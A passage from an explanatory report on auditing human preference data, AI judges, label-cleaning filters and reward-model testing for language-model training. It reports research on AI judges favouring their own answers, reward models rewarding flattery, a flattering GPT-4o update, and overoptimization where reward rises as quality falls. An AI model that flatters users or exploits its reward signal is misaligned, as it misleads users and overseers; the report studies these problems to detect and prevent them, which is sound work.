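Finally, some majority views should not be followed. A majority can be wrong about a fact, indifferent to a minority's serious needs, or willing to let a model harm people who have no vote. OpenAI also points out that its participants judged each answer in isolation, without having to consider wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation or child safety. A person's preference about one conversation may not reflect what they would think, after consideration, of a rule applied to millions of conversations.

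For this reason, developers should keep limits on harm separate from votes about quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts. For a model trained on both kinds of label, the figure was 25.1%, because the helpfulness labels could outweigh the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests, so a developer needs both kinds of judgment and an explicit rule for when one overrides the other.

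Setting such limits gives the developer a great deal of power, since a company could describe any inconvenient public preference as unsafe. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the developer published the limits before the consultation and later gave a reason for every proposal it rejected. OpenAI has released the data from its 2025 exercise, so outsiders can apply other rules to the same rankings and see whether different proposals would have won.

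## Can AI judges and automatic filters check human feedback?

Most checks on raters' work, such as asking for their reasons, are slow, so developers give much of the checking to AI. They do this in three ways. An AI judge can replace the raters and label the pairs itself. A filter can compare people's labels with the judgments of AI models and remove or reverse the doubtful ones. Or an AI can offer criticism or evidence to a person who still makes the decision.

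### AI judges in place of raters

The move to replace human raters with AI began with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to follow a set of written principles. An AI judge then picked the answer in each pair that better followed a principle, and these choices replaced human labels about harmlessness. People still supplied the labels about helpfulness.

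In 2023, strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Newer results depend heavily on the type of question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had AI judges relabel pairs that people had already checked carefully. The judges matched the checked labels on 75% of objective pairs but only 63% of subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched them on 81% and 76%, respectively.

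*PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with people in this way, because people also disagree with each other. Here the judges trailed people by 6 points on objective questions and by 13 on subjective ones. The comparison may be a little unfair to the unaided people, since the checked labels came from raters who could use search engines and chatbots.

Judges also have biases that may not show up in an agreement figure. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that general models scored 8 to 24 points lower on a stricter measure that accounts for the order of the answers than on overall accuracy, and models specially trained as judges scored 10 to 45 points lower. Reward models had no gap because they score each answer separately. A developer can reduce this problem by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and treating contradictory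 verdicts as ties, but this doubles the cost.

Swapping does not correct length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length-related bias in three of the four models it examined, all except the one from Skywork. Fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). As with reward models, a judge can get a higher agreement score by sharing the raters' biases.

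Judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, even the two whose answers ranked last. Comparing verdicts on the same answer matters because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

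*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found the opposite bias in four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which marked its own answers down. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so they may not conflict, but a developer can't assume that a strong model is a fair judge. Hiding the author's name probably won't remove the bias, since other research links self-preference to how familiar a text seems to the judge. If a company trained a new model on an older model's verdicts, self-preference could lead the older model to reward answers just for sounding like its own.

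### Checking human labels against a committee

An AI filter checks human judgments for mistakes after people have made them. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) applied one to Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset of about 170,000 pairs. They counted how many of eight reward models, chosen for their high scores on RewardBench, agreed with each human label.

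All eight committee members agreed with 37% of the labels, and four to seven agreed with another 37%. One to three agreed with 19%, and none with the remaining 7%. The researchers conclude that over a quarter of the dataset is potentially unreliable. But disagreement with the committee doesn't prove a label is wrong, so they also had three people reassess 160 pairs, 40 from each group. These annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability and designed a cleaning method that treats these sources differently.

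| Source | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | Asked for date ideas other than board games, the chosen answer suggests board games | Reverse the label |
| Highly subjective request | One answer suggests shopping and the other a zoo | Keep |
| Different criteria | One answer responds directly and the other asks a follow-up question | Keep |
| Different thresholds | Some raters call two weak answers equally bad, while others see a slight winner | Keep |
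| Both answers harmful | Both explain how to cheat in an exam | Remove |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | Both wander off to television shows | Remove |

This division is useful because it separates mistakes from differences between people, and separates both from forced choices that contain little information. The automatic method can only approximate it. The method reverses every label that all eight models reject, and removes pairs from the harmlessness data when only one to three models agree with the label. It keeps everything else.

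The case for reversing labels rests on a small sample. Yeh and colleagues report that human mistakes explained 64% of the unanimously rejected labels, but that figure covers only pairs where their own annotators also voted against the original label. The published percentages fit 21 mistakes among 33 such pairs, and 21 is about half of the 40 pairs they sampled. For one rejected label, the rater had preferred an answer that told the user to ask the dog what it wanted for Christmas over one that suggested a bed and toys. This was probably a mistake, but the rater may have enjoyed the joke, and the committee would have voted the same way in either case.

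GPT-4o judged that a model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would also score above 50%. The researchers report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they seem to have cleaned the test set as well, which would make the test easier.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

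Cleaning methods are hard to compare when each team tests its own. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built PrefCleanBench to test 13 methods on four preference datasets. For each combination, they trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data using DPO and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 200 prompts, and a reward model not used in the cleaning scored the answers.

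Some methods used a single AI judge or a committee of six reward models. Others used reward models trained on the dataset they were cleaning, or ignored the labels and selected pairs by features such as the complexity of the prompt. The table gives the reward model's average scores for five of the methods. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
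|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only labels that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that one AI judge rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

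Of the 13 methods, only removing the labels that most of the committee rejected raised the score on all four datasets. The gain was large on PKU-SafeRLHF and tiny on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. Reversing labels usually did worse than removing them. Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 pairs and found many greetings, vague questions and requests with missing information, for which a label is nearly meaningless whether or not it is reversed.

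Majority removal also worked well with other training methods, beating no cleaning on the same reward score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. Results were less consistent with other base models. Across four of them, majority removal helped every time on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. A developer therefore can't assume that it will help on a new dataset.

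It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing wrong labels. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts raised the score on the Anthropic data without checking any labels, despite discarding over 96% of the training pairs. None of the 13 methods removed pairs at random, which would have been a useful comparison. Removing only unanimously rejected pairs nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, although majority removal deletes all those pairs and more. Yeh and Li don't explain this result or report repeated training runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

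### Curation against volume in Skywork-Reward-V2

Neither committee used new human labels. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI instead used a small amount of careful human work to guide a much larger automatic filter. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train their reward models. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by AI.

The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

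1. People labelled a "gold" set. They could consult search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. The team trained a reward model on it and tested the model on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, software fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, four if the model had been right with 60% confidence, and one if it had been right with 90% confidence. This concentrated the work on the model's weak spots.
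4. AI judges labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

The second stage handled tens of millions of pairs without further human work. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with both a reward model trained on human-checked pairs and either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve on the starting model. But with only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The team compared models by their average scores on several reward-model benchmarks.

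Most of the improvement came from human guidance. After eight rounds, the average score was 72.2 with uncurated data, 74.2 with a filter that used only AI, and 79.0 with human guidance. Reversing the rejected labels instead of discarding them raised it to 83.0. The quality of the human work also mattered. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while those who also had background notes, tools and a detailed protocol improved it by 3.2 points.

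The success of reversing labels seems to contradict PrefCleanBench, but an audit by Liu and colleagues suggests an explanation. They asked people to check samples of the labels that different filters had kept or reversed. People agreed with 57% and 61% of the reversals made by two ordinary reward models, and with 92% of those made by Skywork's human-guided pair of models. Reversing labels is therefore risky when the filter is wrong about 40% of the time, but can work when it is wrong about 8% of the time.

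These results mostly concern questions with fairly clear answers. The team classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective, gave those priority, and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide which answer was better. This approach is sensible for finding mistakes, but the results don't show how a filter should treat careful people who disagree.

### When a filter approves what it already believes

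Like Dawid–Skene, a committee can misclassify careful raters as careless when they are in the minority. If its models learned from data in which most raters preferred blunt answers, the filter will delete many labels that favour gentle ones, leaving data that favours bluntness more strongly than the original did. If developers train the next committee on this filtered data, it will classify labels that favour gentle answers as mistakes with even more confidence.

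A committee of similar models offers little protection. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data. Three of the six committee members in PrefCleanBench build on the same Google model, Gemma-2-27B. In the Skywork audit, combining two ordinary reward models gave 60% agreement on reversed labels, no better than the stronger one alone.

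Testing can be circular as well. If the reward model that scores the final answers tends to favor the same answers as the committee, a filter will look successful partly because it removed preferences that conflict with both. Yeh and Li repeated their scoring with two other reward models, and majority removal still scored best in seven of eight cases. But one of those models belongs to the same series as a committee member, and the scores don't measure whether the filter kept unusual but genuine preferences.

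Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence made another true, made it false or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

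When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid–Skene didn't help, and on one dataset it was less accurate than a simple majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). On the preference pairs, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%, but a developer would need examples with known answers to identify that judge.

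Human panels had about twice as many effective votes. That comparison probably overstates the human figure somewhat, because Kohli drew labels at random from the pool instead of following individuals, which hides any habits of particular raters. Some of the models' "errors" may also have been reasonable minority readings, since the dataset included many sentences that people disagreed about. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

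Other studies also find that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

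### Making filters less circular

In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies (0.39 on average) than between models from the same company (0.44). Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the most similar errors of any pair. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the panel's number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Developers should therefore measure how often models make the same mistakes, instead of assuming that models from different companies err independently.

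Human audits work better. Liu and colleagues estimate that a human label cost them between $0.10 and $0.70. At that price, checking 100 deleted labels would cost at most $70 and would measure the filter's accuracy to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell a 92% accurate filter from a 60% accurate one. The auditors also need to have varied preferences. If they all prefer blunt answers, they will approve deleting labels that favour gentle ones.

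Developers could also remove only clear errors. On all four PrefCleanBench datasets, removing only the labels that every model rejected did worse than removing those that a majority rejected. This is weak evidence against the approach, because similar models can all reject a label that isn't clearly wrong, and the benchmark's scores would not reward a filter for preserving unusual preferences. Deleting a label because of a false statement that someone can look up is safer than deleting it because a committee of models rated a response's tone poorly.

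Filters can flag data for further human review instead of deleting it. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck labels that every model rejects, and assigning more raters to pairs on which the models disagree. They also recommend letting raters answer "both are bad", which would keep many of the least informative labels out of the data.

### Do AI assistants make raters more accurate?

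AI can also help during rating. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how well an AI fact-checker and human raters classified 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people and using the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

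The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. When the assistant also showed its verdict, explanation or confidence, raters relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help began to reduce their accuracy.

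In a follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, from general knowledge to spotting deception. On questions where the AI had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the AI's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions therefore gave little help in catching the AI's mistakes. People also tended to favor the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The test used only 122 questions and one model, GPT-5-mini, and none of the raters were recruited as experts.

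In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate overall when checking its suggested labels, because they accepted fewer wrong ones. They also changed more of the correct labels.

Deference to AI is harder to detect when there is no right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels shifted towards AI suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. If an assistant told every rater that the gentler answer was better, raters would agree more often and their labels would still count as human feedback, as do those from contractors who secretly use chatbots. Developers can limit this by asking raters to choose before they see the AI's view, which Jain and colleagues cite as a way to reduce over-reliance. Recording raters' choices before and after they see it would also show how often the AI changed their minds, and in which direction.

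## How can a reward model be tested before it is used?

A reward model needs its own test, because even careful checks on raters and labels don't show what the model has learned from them. The standard test is to hold back some preference pairs during training, then count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. This takes little effort and exposes a model that has learned nothing useful. Disagreement between raters keeps the highest possible accuracy below 100%, so a developer should compare the model's accuracy with that limit.

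Held-out accuracy can still be misleading because the test labels share any faults in the training labels. A reward model that has learned the raters' preference for flattery can therefore score higher than one that hasn't.

The test also contains only answers that existed before training. Suppose none of them opens with three sentences of praise for the user's cover letter. The test then can't show how the reward model scores such openings. If it scores them highly, training will steer the language model towards them, and the developer won't have seen the problem in the test results.

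### How RewardBench 2 works

A test can avoid inheriting raters' faults by using answers that are plainly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots, so existing reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

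| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains an error, according to two AI judges |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule that software can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | It mishandles a risky request, for example by explaining how to build a tattoo gun at home |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
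| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow |

In the ties domain, where questions have several correct answers, a reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. The gap between correct and incorrect answers should also be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If a model scores "red" far above "green" as a colour of the rainbow, that preference is arbitrary, and training could amplify it.

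The final score is the average of the six domains. Models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The highest score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, for a Skywork model that scored only 66.3 on precise instructions. They deliberately left out safety topics on which people reasonably disagree, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can detect mistakes and provides little information about whose values the model favours.

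### Do the scores predict anything?

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in two uses. One was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in tests of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none.

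Reinforcement learning gave different results. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A reward model "matches" here if it was built on a Tulu model and learned from prompts like those used in the PPO training.

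| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and competent | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched but very weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Llama Instruct model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

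Among the nine competent, matched reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better trained model. The trained model with the highest result (60.7) used the reward model that ranked eighth on the benchmark, and the correlation between benchmark scores and training results was slightly negative, at about −0.25. All nine results lie within 1.2 points of one another, so the differences may be due to chance. The benchmark did identify the very weak reward models, some of which the researchers had made by training on reversed labels, so developers can use it to rule out bad ones.

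The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 selection. In reinforcement learning, they did worse than every competent, matched model, and one raised the average by only 0.4 points. Technical incompatibility did not cause the gap, since all 17 models divided text into the same units. The gap also persisted when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

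Malik and colleagues don't establish why matching matters. They found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a mismatched one may reward a style that the language model can imitate only by making the content of its answers worse. Best-of-16 selection would limit this problem, because it can choose only among answers the language model already gives. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model.

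These results probably understate what can go wrong, because Malik and colleagues report the best version of each reward model saved during training. A model that improved and then deteriorated would still look good.

### When greater accuracy produces a worse model

Other experiments have found that the more accurate of two reward models can give worse results in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges of five sizes to evaluate creative writing. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak.

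With judges of 4 billion parameters, the language model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. With the immediate judge, it peaked at 961. (These are Elo ratings, a relative scale like the one used in chess.)

Those ratings came from a larger AI judge, not from people. That judge was trained on Reddit votes and also gave immediate verdicts, so it may have shared some preferences with the smaller immediate judges. A limited follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

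A reward model can also produce poor results by giving every answer nearly the same score. Some training algorithms compare several answers to one prompt and learn nothing when the scores are equal. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was very accurate on a fixed test, but its scores hardly varied within any group of answers examined. The scores from a judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied more, and training with that judge produced the best language model. The researchers examined only eight groups of four answers per judge, but developers can measure score variation on a larger sample before training.

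### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

If an AI judge writes out its reasoning, a developer can check the reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Reply A is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while reply B is clinical. A judge that prefers A because of the bullet points is right for a bad reason, and a language model trained with it may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

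Researchers compared two judges with almost equal accuracy on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether each judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. The reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers trained a language model with each judge, the rewards rose both times. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

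Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of all pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. It was 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges they used to train models, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained models' average results, compared with 0.37 for accuracy on HelpSteer3.

The paper doesn't state how many judges these figures cover, but both can be reproduced with RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3. RRM-32B strongly affects the result. Without it, the correlations are about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, and six models are too few to tell those apart. The collapse is still an important finding because the accuracy scores didn't indicate it. But the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy is generally a poor predictor or that fidelity is a nearly perfect one.

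More direct evidence that reasons matter comes from Lai and colleagues, who trained some judges with a reward for correct verdicts and others with a reward only when the reasons matched too. Language models trained with the second kind of judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the first kind, when the judges were smaller, and 61.7 compared with 59.4 when they were larger. During the judges' training, a cheaper open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked their reasons against explanations that Gemini had written or compiled, so a sound reason missing from Gemini's explanation could count as a failure. The method also doesn't work for an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

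### Testing for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular person, whereas RewardBench 2 treats a right answer as right for everybody. It used 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted to know. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. The best reward model chose the suitable answer about 75% of the time, while an AI judge that saw the list was right at least 97% of the time.

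In the main test, the reward models had no information about the user, so they could succeed only when the answer that suited the user was also better in general. The suitable answers were somewhat better in general, with people rating them about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6.

Ma and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's ranking of six reward models matched their ranking in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these results are very weak evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in use. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both uses. Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models left the language model worse than it was at the start. The researchers used a tiny language model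 and no penalty for drift, which may have made the training unusually unstable.

### How the base model affects a reward model's values

A benchmark score doesn't show which values a reward model favours when several answers are acceptable. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this, in which a reward model scores every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work with this method compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

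The researchers then tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. They used a psychologists' word list that separates agency (words about individual goals, such as "success") from communion (words about relationships, such as "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just favouring familiar words.

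A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families was in the same direction for the best and worst things, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

Both model families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 and none.

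To find the source, Christian and colleagues examined the original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training, and found the same difference in the probabilities the models gave to the words. The researchers then trained new reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove it, and even that many did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on the other two.

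The study used one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a cover letter, and no language models were trained to see whether the difference carried over. It also has no human benchmark, so it can't show which family is closer to what raters wanted. But it does show that two developers could buy identical labels and get reward models with different preferences, so a developer that finds an unwanted preference shouldn't assume it came from the raters.

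### Comparing rewards with public opinion

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with survey respondents. The method gives a reward model a survey question with each possible answer in turn and converts the scores into shares:

share of answer i = exp(rᵢ) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

Suppose a reward model scores the answers "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" 2, 1 and 0, which gives them shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, while a group of people divides 30%, 40% and 30%. The distance between the two is how far the model's shares would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Alignment, which is 0.71 here, is 1 minus that distance as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

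Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from surveys of Americans, comparing the models with 60 demographic groups. The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups from most to least aligned was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model which group to represent made almost no difference.

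A high alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model reflects a group's opinions. If the model in the example gave all three answers the same score, its shares would be 33% each and its alignment would rise to 0.97, even though it would favor none of them. Such a model would align closely with any group whose answers are evenly spread. This may partly explain why groups with strong ideologies ranked low. The results also may not apply to newer reward models, because most of the data date from 2024.

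Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the models' results differed. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. When the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that it's impossible to know. One reward model, Beaver, never gave such an answer its highest score on the questions in the set. A developer therefore has to test its own reward model, because another model's results are a poor guide.

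### A test plan for one reward model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new reward model should replace the current one for a chatbot that comments on users' writing. The plan below needs about 5,300 human judgments, which would cost about $500 to $3,700 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per label that Skywork's team paid.

**Accuracy by level of agreement.** Five new raters judge each of 600 held-out pairs, with the option of saying that they can't tell. The developer then sorts the pairs by how the votes split and calculates how often each reward model matches an individual vote. The results might look like this:

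| Votes | Pairs | Best possible | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 300 | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 4–1 | 200 | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 3–2 | 100 | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| All | 600 | 87% | 75% | 76% |

The new model has higher overall accuracy because it matches the majority choice more often on pairs people disagree on. But it gets 16% of the clearest pairs wrong, compared with 10% for the current model. The current model may therefore be better for a chatbot that should avoid obvious mistakes.

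The developer should also check the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 4–1 split among five raters corresponds to a gap of about 1.39, and a 3–2 split to about 0.41. If the model's gaps are equally large for both, its scores are overconfident on contested questions. Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this problem. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that reward models with realistic confidence tend to score higher on RewardBench 2, but the correlation is imperfect.

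A developer can test a reward model on pairs of replies that differ in one feature. A language model rewrites each of 100 replies in two ways, once with extra length but no new information and once with added praise. Someone checks that the advice hasn't changed, and three raters then compare each rewrite with the original. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses this approach to measure how often a reward model prefers the altered version and how far its choices differ from people's. If the model prefers the flattering version in 70 of the 100 cases and most of the raters prefer it in only 35, the model gives praise more weight than the raters do.

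Raters may like flattery too, so the developer also needs its own guidelines, under which praise for a weak cover letter is wrong even if raters enjoy it. Questions with known answers can provide another check. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models would stop favoring a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. They did so in 22% to 55% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions.

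In a group-level audit, the developer chooses two groups of users who may want different things, such as religious and secular people, and recruits 100 raters from each. The raters judge 100 pairs of responses where values could affect which one they prefer. Each rater judges four pairs, so each pair receives four judgments per group. With 400 judgments from each group, a difference of less than about 7 points in the reward model's accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance.

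If the reward model matches 70% of secular raters' choices and 60% of religious raters' choices, the developer should check how often members of each group agree with one another. If agreement is equally high in both groups, the model represents religious raters less well. If religious raters mostly disagree among themselves, no single set of scores could match all their choices.

It's also worth training a second reward model on the same labels, starting from a different base model. Where the two models rank a pair of answers differently, the base model may have influenced the ranking, and people should review those pairs first.

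A developer can test a reward model in a small training run with the language model it plans to release, because a reward model that suits one language model may not suit another. Before the run, the developer can have the reward model pick the best of several answers from that language model and ask people whether the choices are good. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends this check after finding that additional training on a model's own outputs improved such choices but lowered benchmark accuracy.

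The developer then saves the language model at three points during training. At each point, raters who supplied none of the training labels compare its answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, without knowing which is which. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the rise in average reward into a rough prediction of how often the new answers should win:

| Stage | Rise in average reward | Predicted win rate | Raters' actual win rate |
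|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 62% | 58% |
| Middle | 1.0 | 73% | 63% |
| Late | 1.6 | 83% | 52% |

With 300 comparisons, each actual win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the early result fits the prediction but the late one is far below it. Reward has kept rising while quality has fallen, a pattern called overoptimization. The developer should stop before the late stage and read the answers to see what the reward model scores too highly.

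When answers are objectively right or wrong, software can do this comparison on a much larger scale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check all 25,600 answers that a small language model produced in each training run. With the paper's reward method, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the model hadn't learned to exploit the reward.

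Tone has no answer key, and new raters who see one reply at a time may miss a problem that builds up over several replies. Users liked GPT-4o's flattering update in short tests before many of them complained about it. Some raters should therefore read ten or more replies in a row from the same model before judging its tone.

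## What happens to a model trained on noisy or biased feedback?

Some bad labels will get past every check on raters, labels and reward models. The harm they do in training depends less on how many there are than on whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

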